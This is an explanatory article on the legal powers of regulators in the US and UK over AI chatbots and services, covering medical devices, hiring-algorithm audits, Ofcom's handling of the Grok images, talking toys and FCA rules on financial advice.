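# When regulators lack legal power over AI services: the gaps and the ways to close them

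## How regulators get their powers, and what counts as a gap

A regulator is a public body that supervises one part of commercial or social life, such as medicines, banking, broadcasting or hiring. It can investigate companies, make rules and impose penalties only because a statute gives it those powers, and the same statute sets their limits. Lawyers call this legal power to investigate and act the regulator's jurisdiction. Most of the statutes now in force are older than ChatGPT and similar services, which advise the public on illness, money and legal trouble and make realistic images on request. Legislators did not have these services in mind when they listed the doctors, devices, financial activities and websites that the statutes cover. Some regulators have since found that an AI service doing harm in their field is not covered by any of these lists.

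Courts hold regulators to their statutes even when the regulator's aim is sensible. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, wanted state regulators to use its method of writing off equipment when they set prices for calls within a state. Its statute gave it broad authority over communication between states but no jurisdiction over charges and practices inside them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not override the states merely because it thought this would serve federal policy best, according to a summary on the legal database Justia.

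A broadly worded mission does not widen a regulator's power either. The Federal Power Commission, then the US energy regulator, had a statutory duty to advance the "public interest", and civil rights groups asked it to forbid discriminatory hiring by the companies it supervised. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1976 that in energy statutes the phrase meant plentiful energy at reasonable prices and gave the Commission no mandate to eliminate discrimination. British courts apply the same principle, called *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers").

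### Five questions that decide whether a regulator can act

1. Is this person covered?
2. Is this activity covered?
3. Is this kind of service or product covered?
4. Is there a sufficient link to the territory?
5. Is there a usable sanction?

A regulator has legal power only if the answer to every one of these questions is yes. Some statutes set no condition under one of the headings, so the answer there is automatically yes. For example, a general ban on misleading consumers applies to nearly any product.

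A regulator can have power over a company without having power over everything the company does. In *Duke Power Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1968), Duke was a public utility under the Commission's supervision, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that it needed permission for a purchase from Clemson University only if the statute covered that kind of transaction. A regulator's power can also depend on the kind of product. The same Commission licensed hydroelectric plants, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that it could not license thermal plants, even those that drew their cooling water from sources under federal control.

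Territorial limits are harder to apply to software than to a factory. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, applies only to tools that employers use "in the city". According to Buck (2023), a benefits consultancy, the city takes this to mean that the job is at a New York office at least part of the time, that it is fully remote but attached to a New York office, or that the employment agency using the tool is in New York.

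A law can ban a practice that the regulator cannot yet sanction. New York City's consumer law forbids both deceptive and "unconscionable" trade practices, roughly those in which a business takes gross advantage of a customer. Yet the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection cannot challenge an unconscionable practice until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking, according to the WilmerHale law firm alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A bill introduced on November 12, 2026 would remove that step.

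### A worked example: advice to stop a medicine

In a hypothetical case, a patient on a prescribed blood thinner reads a message written by AI software, "You can stop taking this now", stops, and has a stroke. What a regulator can do about it depends on how the message reached the patient. The answers here follow US law in outline.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool for help advising a patient about a prescription and sends the patient its answer. The state medical board has power over the doctor because it licenses doctors, and over the activity because advising a patient about a prescription is the practice of medicine. The board's power doesn't depend on which software the doctor used. The patient lives in the state that issued the licence, and the board can suspend or revoke it. All five conditions are met, but only for the doctor. The board has no power over the company that made the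 tool, and health care providers object to this arrangement. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have lobbied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

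Now suppose the message came from a health app that its maker sells as a medication adviser. No licensed doctor took part, so the main regulator is the FDA rather than the medical board. The FDA regulates manufacturers that market devices, so its power here depends almost entirely on whether the app is a device. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the agency's oversight extends to generative AI products that meet the statutory definition of a device, and that the agency considers a product's intended use. An app that people buy to manage their prescriptions looks like a device on that test. Selling it to American users brings it within the FDA's territory. The FDA can send warning letters and go to court to stop sales, which works on any maker with something to lose in the United States.

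One lawyer told the trade publication MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that offers personalised wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no FDA review before launch. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that used generative AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions covers only tools for health professionals and announces no policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers for patients.

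Finally, suppose the patient had typed the question into a general-purpose chatbot, one built for any topic, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The medical board again has no licence holder, so it can't use its heaviest penalty, which is to take away a licence. For the FDA, the question is whether the chatbot is a medical device. In its 2024 paper, the FDA takes the view that foundation models, the large models on which such chatbots run, are not generally intended for use as devices. The exchange felt like medical advice to the patient, but the FDA's power depends on the product's intended purpose, not on how much a user trusts it. The developer may also be in another state or country.

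Regulators' powers vary by country because each legislature decided for itself who may give medical advice, what makes software a medical device and which online services a safety regulator oversees. In the United States, for example, state boards license doctors, while in the United Kingdom a single national council does.

### What counts as a jurisdictional gap

A jurisdictional gap exists when a regulator responsible for a kind of harm has no legal power to act against conduct that causes it. The chatbot in the example may fall into such a gap, because protecting people from dangerous advice about medicines is the job of medical regulators. The Federal Power Commission's inability to police hiring was not a gap, because workplace discrimination was the responsibility of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and had never been the energy regulator's.

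Four other situations look the same from outside, because in each of them a regulator does nothing.

Sometimes nobody knows whether the law gives a regulator a power, because no regulator has tried to use it and no court has ruled. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes a notice that it does not address whether the approaches it discusses fall within existing legal authority or would need new authority. The paper raises the idea of assessing generative devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices able to perform a doctor's duties. They may be right, but their view is a prediction until the FDA acts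 and somebody challenges it in court.

Higher law can also block a power that a regulator has. The free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution may protect an adviser's words, or a software company's, against a state licensing statute that plainly covers them. Federal law also displaces state law that conflicts with it or, in the terms of the 1986 telephone ruling, stands as an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. Rewriting the state regulator's statute would close a true gap, but it would not remove these barriers. A federal agency, however, can displace state law only while it acts within the authority that Congress gave it.

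The two remaining cases are a regulator that does not use a power it has and a regulator that has too few staff to use it. Though distinct in theory, they are hard to tell apart in practice, as New York City found.

### An unused power: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates or choose people for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of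 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75, below the four-fifths that federal officials use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

Researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 published audit reports and 12 published notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

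In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the Department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". Auditors posing as complainants called the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city advised one caller to take the complaint to the employer at issue. The Department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The law also allowed the Department to investigate without a complaint, but it rarely did.

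The Department cited limited capacity. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told a City Council committee that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that it had not received a significant number of complaints. This explanation has some merit, but the Comptroller's findings weaken much of it. Low complaint numbers prove little when three in four test calls were misdirected. The Department had already reviewed the documents containing the 17 potential violations, and it judged them without following its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. Too few staff might explain why the Department reviewed only 32 companies, but it is a weaker explanation for why it missed most of the problems in them.

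After the audit, the Department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined, among other things, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Its approach then changed with its leadership. Under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the Department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy stressed enforcing existing laws. None of this required an amendment to Local Law 144, because the Department had held the power since 2023.

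Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that the law's duties apply only where the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. An employer whose managers give the score less weight than their own judgment is outside the law, so the 253 employers without a published audit are not necessarily all breaking it. Their applicants still have some protection because, as Buck explains, claims that a tool discriminated go to a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

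### Ranking the evidence for a gap

A court ruling is the best evidence that a regulator lacks a power. The 1975 decision on thermal plants established that the Federal Power Commission lacked power over them, and only Congress could change that. Rulings from lower courts and tribunals are less conclusive because an appeal can reverse them, as happened in the UK litigation over the facial-recognition company Clearview AI.

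The regulator's own statement comes next, as when Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, said it could not investigate images made with the standalone version of the chatbot Grok. Regulators know their statutes well and rarely deny having a power they would like to use. In the thermal plant case, the Supreme Court gave weight to the Commission's consistent view that its authority excluded such plants. But an agency that lacks money or the will to act may find a narrow reading convenient, and its wording can mislead. Mayuga described hiring algorithms as an issue "outside the scope of the agency" in the same testimony in which she acknowledged the agency's duty to enforce Local Law 144. She was talking about expertise, but a hasty reader could take this as a statement about legal power.

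Even a careful outside commentator's inference is the weakest of the three. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, without qualification, that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. The FDA's own statements are narrower. Its 2024 paper makes a general observation about what foundation models are intended for. According to the minutes (FDA, 2025), the chair of its November 2025 advisory meeting said that the discussion would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which was a decision about the agenda. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the 2026 discussion paper does not clarify which generative AI functions count as devices at all. None of this would rule out action against a general-purpose chatbot whose maker began to promote it for managing prescriptions.

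## Laws that cover only listed kinds of service or product

Many safety statutes apply only to the kinds of service or product they list, so a harmful new kind of service can fall outside them. In early 2026, for example, the UK regulator Ofcom could investigate a social network over sexualised AI images but had no power over the making of such images in a separate app.

### The Grok images of January 2026

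Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available on its own website and app. It also has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it in public posts to make or alter pictures. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using this account to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The law firm Macfarlanes called this the "put her in a bikini" affair, after a request that users made, in *X marks the spot* (2026).

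Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday to explain how it was protecting UK users, which X did. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken proper steps to keep them from people in the UK, removed them quickly and used effective age checks for pornography. By 15 January X said it had restricted the Grok account, but Ofcom kept the case open.

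xAI had also replied to Ofcom by the Friday deadline, and Ofcom considered whether to investigate it too. The answer came on 3 February. Ofcom (2026) announced that it was currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the "standalone" Grok service, meaning Grok's own website and app, because of the way the law relates to chatbots.

The images were just as illegal in the app as on X. It was already a crime to possess sexual images of children, whether or not a computer had generated them, or to share an intimate image of anyone without consent. From 6 February it was also a crime to create or request such an image. Police could therefore pursue the person who typed the request, but Ofcom had difficulty acting against the company whose product generated the image.

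### The three kinds of service in the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's power over online services comes from the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which applies broadly to three kinds of service.

A user-to-user service, such as a social network, is one where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows sharing, even if nobody has used it yet and no matter how small a part of the service such content makes up.

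A search service is one that is, or includes, a search engine. Under section 229 of the Act, a tool that searches several websites or databases is a search engine, but a tool that searches only one is not.

The Act also applies to services that publish or display pornography themselves, rather than host what their users post. Parliament did consider generative AI here. Section 79 covers pornography that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user ever sees it, but excludes text-only content.

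A company's duties depend on the kind of service it provides. User-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. The main duty of a service that publishes its own pornography is to keep children out with highly effective age checks, and it must keep a written record of how it does so.

All three kinds of service need a link with the UK, such as a significant number of UK users. Ofcom did not cite this condition as an obstacle in the Grok case. Its reading of the rest comes down to three questions about a chatbot:

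1. Can users share content with one another through it? If so, it is a user-to-user service, and Ofcom has power over the content that users can share.
2. Does it search more than one website or database to answer? If so, it is a search service, and Ofcom has power over what the search brings up.
3. Can it generate pornographic images, video or audio? If so, its provider must use age checks.

If the answer to every question is no, the Act does not apply to the chatbot. A single yes brings the service within the Act, but not everything the chatbot produces. Ofcom made this point in its February statement, and the Grok decision depends on it.

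### Four services under Ofcom's test

Grok inside X is the simplest of the four. X is a user-to-user service, and under section 55 of the Act a user's content includes anything the user generates with software or an automated tool. An image that someone asks Grok to post on X is therefore content that other users may encounter, and X has the same duties over it as over a photograph that a user uploads.

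When someone asks the Grok app for a picture, the app shows the picture only to that person. The picture also comes from the model rather than from a search, so the duties on illegal content do not apply. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must have age checks, and in February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate the company on that ground. Age checks keep children from seeing pornography, but they do not protect a woman whose photograph an adult has altered. By January Ofcom had fined one "nudification" site, which used AI to undress people in pictures, for lacking robust age checks.

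Ofcom said that it could not investigate one thing that xAI's product did, and that it was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks. Some accounts overstate this decision. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, recorded that Ofcom had found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction, and Macfarlanes wrote that Ofcom could not directly investigate the company.

Ofcom's power can begin later, if the user posts the picture on a social network. The network then has duties over it, wherever the user made it. But email, SMS and MMS messages are exempt, so a picture made in the app and sent to a victim's classmates by MMS may never come under those duties.

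Many of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, fall partly within the Act because they can search the web. A search service's duties cover only its search content and the design, operation and use of the search engine. Section 57 defines search content as what a user may encounter in or through search results. If a user asks a chatbot about ways to self-harm and it retrieves a forum page that encourages self-harm, that page is search content, but Ofcom has no power over the same advice if the chatbot composes it from its model without searching.

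Chatbots often decide for themselves to run a search. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that the pages they retrieve this way may not count as search results, which the Act defines as content that a search engine presents in response to a request "made by the user". However, the Act defines a search broadly, to include any text or speech input, which favours Ofcom. The Act also says that a service does not "include" a search engine that somebody else controls, so a chatbot company that buys its search results from another firm could argue that it runs no search service. Ofcom's February statement did not address this argument.

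The fourth service, Joi.com, is a companion app that lets people have personal or romantic conversations with an AI character. On 15 January, three days after the X case began, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into the site's provider, Novi Ltd, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. Ofcom suspected that the site lacked highly effective age checks for pornography.

Ofcom's case page on Novi (2026) cites sections 12 and 36, the children's duties for services where users can share content. The three questions suggest that Ofcom would instead use the rules for services that publish their own pornography. Ofcom did not explain the choice on the page, but the likely reason is that users of Joi.com can make material that other users can see. The choice matters for Novi because these duties go well beyond age checks. The case was still open in June 2026.

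The Act would not cover a companion app with no sharing, no search and no images, even if its conversations were sexually explicit, because of the exemption for text. Ofcom could not require the app to check users' ages.

### The dispute over Ofcom's reading

Ofcom had sounded more confident in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It sent the letter after the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of a chatbot platform had created bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died. The letter explained which AI services the Act covered but did not mention that some fell outside it.

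Most of the letter fits the later test, since it names the same three kinds of service. The two conflict over chatbots that users create for other users to talk to. In 2024 Ofcom wrote that anything these "user chatbots" produce is user-generated content and that the Act regulates it. In February 2026 it wrote that a one-to-one exchange with a chatbot, without search or sharing, is outside the duties on illegal content.

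Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, calls the 2024 reading questionable because user-generated content must be content that another user may encounter, and nobody else sees a private chat with a bot. This is a strong objection, but section 55 offers a possible counterargument that Rei-Anderson does not discuss. It counts a bot as a user if the bot interacts with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it. The bot and the person talking to it would then be separate users, and each of the bot's replies would pass between them. The counterargument is weakest on control, because the provider runs the model that composes every answer, even though a member of the public may have written the character.

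The clause on bots would not have helped Ofcom with the Grok app anyway, because xAI controls Grok. On the Grok images, Ofcom's reading of the law looks right, and the government shares it. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), about amendments to a crime bill, the two ministers stated that AI services which draw only on their own model and have no sharing function "remain unregulated". Ofcom had published the same test in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) on 18 December, before the scandal, so it did not invent the reading to avoid a difficult case.

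The scope of the Online Safety Act was less clear to outsiders. Figueiredo (2025) reported for the news service MLex in November that an Ofcom official, Mark Bunting, had described the regulator's approach to chatbots as "case by case". In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron spoke of differences of opinion between Parliament and the regulator over the Act's scope, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Legislators may well have meant the Act to cover more than it did. But they wrote a clause to cover pornographic images that only one user sees, and no such clause for illegal images in general. Ministers have since obtained a power to extend the Act to more AI services.

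Rei-Anderson doubts that extending the Act would achieve much on its own. The Act's main purpose is to make platforms limit the spread of harmful content. For example, a user-to-user service must assess how easily, quickly and widely content may spread on it, which fits poorly with a conversation between one person and a machine. The duties also refer to "algorithms", a word the Act uses 22 times but never defines, and it is uncertain whether it covers language models. Enforcement could also go too far. Companies might have to monitor private conversations, and a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, might have to assess every model.

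The criticism is persuasive about the duties on illegal content but less so about the Act as a whole. The Act defines harm to include harm from the nature of content as well as from its spread, and its pornography rules already apply to a picture even if only one person sees it. Parliament could have written a similar rule for illegal images.

### The X investigation and the data protection route

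Ofcom's investigation of X was still open at the start of December 2026, almost eleven months after it began. Ofcom had sent X legally binding information requests and, according to Digital Policy Alert, had announced a behavioural audit in which its own researchers would test X and Grok on X. It had not announced a provisional decision, in which it would set out its case and give X a chance to respond.

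Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to concentrate on illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It set aside the children's duties without making any finding on them. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age verification could, in certain conditions, still open pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has promised another update before the end of the year.

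The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, the day Ofcom explained the limits of its powers. The investigation covers both the development and the deployment of Grok. Data protection law applies when an organisation processes personal data, whatever kind of online service it runs, and a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. The ICO can therefore examine whether the companies used people's pictures lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images, even if only the person who requested an image saw it. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

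This fills much of the gap that Ofcom described, but only because the victims were real people. A chatbot can encourage a user to self-harm without misusing anybody's data, so data protection law is poorly suited to dealing with such cases.

### Medical devices: what a product is for

The Online Safety Act sorts services mainly by what they can do, whereas US medical-device law sorts products by their intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A product that works mainly through chemical action in the body is a drug instead. Software can also be a device.

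The FDA can look beyond a company's own label when deciding whether a product is a medical device. Under its rules, evidence of intended use includes the product's design, how the company distributes and advertises it, and what the company writes or says about it. Cooley, a law firm that analysed the rules for chatbot companies in 2026, cites a 1992 federal ruling on surgical gloves in which the court held that a manufacturer cannot escape the definition of a device merely by saying it did not intend to sell one. A "not medical advice" notice therefore gives a chatbot company only limited protection.

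The FDA regulates wellness software less strictly, partly because of a statute and partly because of its own policy. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, so the FDA cannot regulate that software as a device. Separately, under a policy it revised in January 2026, the agency does not examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. It could withdraw that policy without a new law.

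Chatbots easily cross the line between wellness and medicine. Cooley contrasts a chatbot that offers generic tips on managing stress with one that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis or treatment. A general-purpose chatbot may do both for the same user. But the company selling it can say that medicine is not the product's purpose, and the FDA took much the same view of foundation models in 2024.

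Cooley believes that the FDA has power over medical chatbots but is declining to use it. Cooley describes the existing framework as "more than sufficient" to reach chatbots that diagnose or treat, and attributes the lack of enforcement to timing and limited resources. The best evidence for this view is that the FDA may look at what a product communicates. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and offered to assess a user. It would be hard to argue that such a character had nothing to do with diagnosis.

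The argument is weaker for a chatbot whose maker promotes no medical use. Its medical statements are replies to users' questions. If every such reply were evidence of the maker's intent, nearly all general-purpose chatbots would be devices, because nearly all will discuss symptoms on request. Cooley is more cautious elsewhere in the same analysis, where it writes that the statute "may" provide a basis for action. Cooley also advises chatbot companies, so it has a reason to warn them of the widest power a regulator might claim.

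The FDA probably has power over a chatbot whose maker designs or advertises it for diagnosis or treatment, so the agency's lack of enforcement there is a choice. Its power over a general-purpose chatbot is doubtful, and will stay so until the agency brings a case or Congress changes the definition of a medical device.

The two tests also give companies different ways to avoid regulation. A chatbot company can leave the Online Safety Act's user-to-user category by removing a share button. To stay outside device law, it has to be careful how it designs and advertises the chatbot.

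### Physical products: the same chatbot in a toy and in a browser

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, which it defines as "tangible" items that result from a method of production. This definition can cover a chatbot built into a physical product but exclude the same chatbot supplied on its own.

Suppose a company sells a stuffed bear that answers children's questions through a chatbot, and the bear tells a six-year-old how to strike a match. The bear is a tangible item, so ministers can make safety rules for it. Those rules can cover what it tells children, because the conversation is part of how the toy works.

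Suppose the company puts the same character on a website, where it gives the same child the same instructions through a laptop. The laptop is a tangible item, but it isn't faulty and its manufacturer had no part in the conversation. The chatbot on its own is not an item, so ministers cannot use the 2025 Act to make rules for it. Ofcom has no power over the site either if it has no sharing, search or pornography. If the company let children publish their chats with the bear for other children to read, the site would become a user-to-user service and Ofcom would have power over the published chats.

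Some products are hard to classify. A toy may be little more than a speaker that connects to an app on a parent's phone, while the model runs on another company's servers. The toy maker could argue that the chatbot is a separate service, not part of the toy. The model can also change after the sale, so a toy that was safe when it was bought may give dangerous answers a year later, even if the physical toy is the same.

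The 2025 Act lets ministers make rules for the bear, but they have not yet made one specifically for talking toys. Britain's main toy safety regulations date from 2011 and deal largely with hazards such as small parts, flammable materials and toxic chemicals. They also include a general requirement that toys must not endanger children's health or safety in foreseeable use, and an enforcement authority could try to apply it to a bear that explains matches. Ministers could remove the doubt with a specific rule for talking toys, but the Act does not let them write the same rule for the website.

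## Laws that cover a listed activity: financial advice from chatbots

Britain's financial rules depend on what a company does, unlike its product safety rules, which depend on whether something is a tangible item. A firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, before it carries on certain listed activities as a business, such as arranging share deals or advising on investments. Regulators use the term "regulatory perimeter" for the line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not. In principle, the technology makes no difference. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, says the FCA can regulate a listed activity whether the company behind it is a bank, a technology firm or a dentist.

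Ministers and Parliament decide which activities the FCA regulates, mainly through the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, and the FCA can only recommend changes. In 2018 the competition regulator recommended that the FCA regulate investment consultants, who advise pension funds. The FCA supports this, but the government dropped its plan to legislate in May 2025. Buy-now-pay-later credit came under FCA oversight in July 2026 because the government did legislate.

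A company that carries out a listed activity without authorisation commits a criminal offence, and the FCA can prosecute it or ask a court to stop it. The developers of general-purpose chatbots are not authorised to give investment advice. The FCA's power over their chatbots' answers therefore depends largely on whether those answers count as a listed activity.

### What makes a statement regulated advice

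Article 53(1) of the 2001 Order defines the activity of advising on investments. The FCA explained the definition to a company that makes AI software for financial advisers, in a reply published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of UK regulators, as DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025). Together with the general condition that the activity be a business, the test has four parts:

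1. The person receiving the statement is an investor or potential investor, or an agent for one.
2. The statement concerns a particular investment, such as a named fund.
3. It is advice on the merits of buying, selling or holding that investment, or of using a right to do so.
4. Whoever gives it does so by way of business, which Mills glosses as continuously and for commercial purposes.

People in the industry call help that falls short of advice "guidance". For example, an adviser gives guidance by explaining that funds tracking a share index usually charge less than funds run by a manager, but gives advice by telling a client to sell one named fund and buy another.

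Mills describes regulated advice more narrowly, as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. That is the right test for most firms with FCA authorisation, because the government narrowed the definition for them in 2018. Unauthorised companies are still subject to the wider wording of article 53(1), which applies whether or not the advice is based on the customer's circumstances. On paper, an unauthorised chatbot developer could therefore be giving regulated advice when a bank saying the same thing would not be.

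### The FCA's position and what users lose

In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA wrote that people who ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with money "aren't receiving regulated advice", and that such tools are not set up to give it. It said a model deployed specifically to provide financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". On this view, an app sold as an AI pension adviser probably needs authorisation and ChatGPT does not, even if both run on the same model.

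The FCA did not ask for more power. Its report lists chatbots under other issues outside the perimeter, not under changes the perimeter needs. Its stated aim was to make sure consumers understand what is regulated.

Users of these chatbots lose two protections. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms without a court case and can order a firm to pay compensation. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) pays customers when an authorised firm has failed and cannot pay them. Suppose two people each lose £20,000 by moving a pension into an unsuitable fund, one on an authorised adviser's advice and the other on a chatbot's. The adviser's client can complain to the firm, then to the ombudsman, and can turn to the FSCS if the firm has collapsed, but the chatbot user can do none of this. The ombudsman's powers, like the FCA's, come from the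 Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and its compulsory remit covers firms within the regulated system. It cannot take up a complaint against a software company just because its chatbot gave a bad answer about money.

In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the FSCS or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong, though 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information.

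The FCA has so far responded by asking for warnings. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to help consumers understand the limits of their models' answers through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline, according to *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026). It could hardly do more than ask, because it considers these companies outside its remit. Disclaimers might correct the mistaken belief of the 44%, but they would not help anyone recover lost money.

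### Three questions to a chatbot

The difference between guidance and advice is easiest to see when one person asks a chatbot three increasingly specific questions.

A 58-year-old saver begins by asking how much anyone can put into an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account, each year. The right answer is £20,000. This is a fact about tax, not a judgement on the merits of a particular investment, so it is not regulated advice, but a wrong answer can still do harm. The Guardian found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could invest £25,000 in an ISA, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. An authorised firm that made this mistake would be held responsible, because the FCA's rules for such firms cover misleading information as well as bad advice. So some of the harm from chatbots would remain outside the FCA's powers even if it interpreted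 "advice" as broadly as possible.

Next, the saver says that retirement is four years away and asks whether people in that position usually hold shares or bonds. The chatbot replies that many move gradually towards bonds. This is more personal, but it is still guidance because it covers only broad types of investment. It would no longer be guidance if the chatbot also named a fund that suits people close to retirement. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to make such suggestions under a scheme called targeted support, which lets them advise groups of customers with common characteristics. They need the FCA's permission to do so.

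Finally, the saver uploads a statement from a personal pension worth £140,000, all of it in a global share fund, and asks whether to switch to the same provider's cautious fund. The chatbot reads the statement and recommends switching the whole amount now. The saver is an investor, the answer concerns two particular funds, and the chatbot gives a view on the merits of selling one and buying the other. The answer also meets the narrower test for authorised firms, because it is based on the saver's own circumstances. The same words in a human adviser's letter to a paying client would clearly be regulated advice.

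The pension question is realistic. In a survey for the Mills Review, one in five people who used AI for personal finance said they had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. The type of pension also matters. The Pensions Regulator oversees occupational schemes, which employers set up for their staff, and these are expressly outside the FCA's remit. A recommendation about a fund inside one of them would be harder to classify.

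### The case that chatbots already give regulated advice

Some lawyers think the FCA has drawn the line in the wrong place. Gareth Fatchett of the law firm FS Legal tested several widely available AI models by asking them for specific financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, he argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny" but acknowledges "genuine legal complications". If the conclusion is wrong, there is no jurisdictional gap here, because the FCA has the power to act against the developers and is choosing not to use it.

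The FCA's own guidance is the best support for this view. The FCA told the software company in the DRCF case that when trading software generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments, those signals are, as a general rule, advice under article 53(1), given by the person responsible for providing the software. An exception applies where the user controls the settings and inputs so closely that the signals are really the user's own. For example, someone who programs a tool to flag any share that falls 10% in a week has made the decision, and the software only carries it out. The saver with the pension set no such rule, but supplied facts and a question, as a client does with a human adviser, and the judgement came from the model.

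The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots differently on the grounds that they "aren't set up" to help with financial advice. But the test in article 53(1) is what someone tells an investor, and the article doesn't mention the purpose of the tool. On its wording alone, the recommendation to switch funds looks like advice.

The argument is harder to make under the business condition, where purpose does matter. For investment activities, the Treasury has set a stricter version of this condition, under which a company must carry on the business of engaging in those activities. A chatbot developer can argue that its business is selling a general assistant and that answers about pensions are a small, incidental part. The counterargument is that a company answering a very large number of investment questions for paying subscribers is doing so continuously and commercially, whatever else it does.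 The developer's position would be much weaker if it took a fee whenever a user bought a fund that the chatbot had recommended. Mills expects referral arrangements and paid placement to develop.

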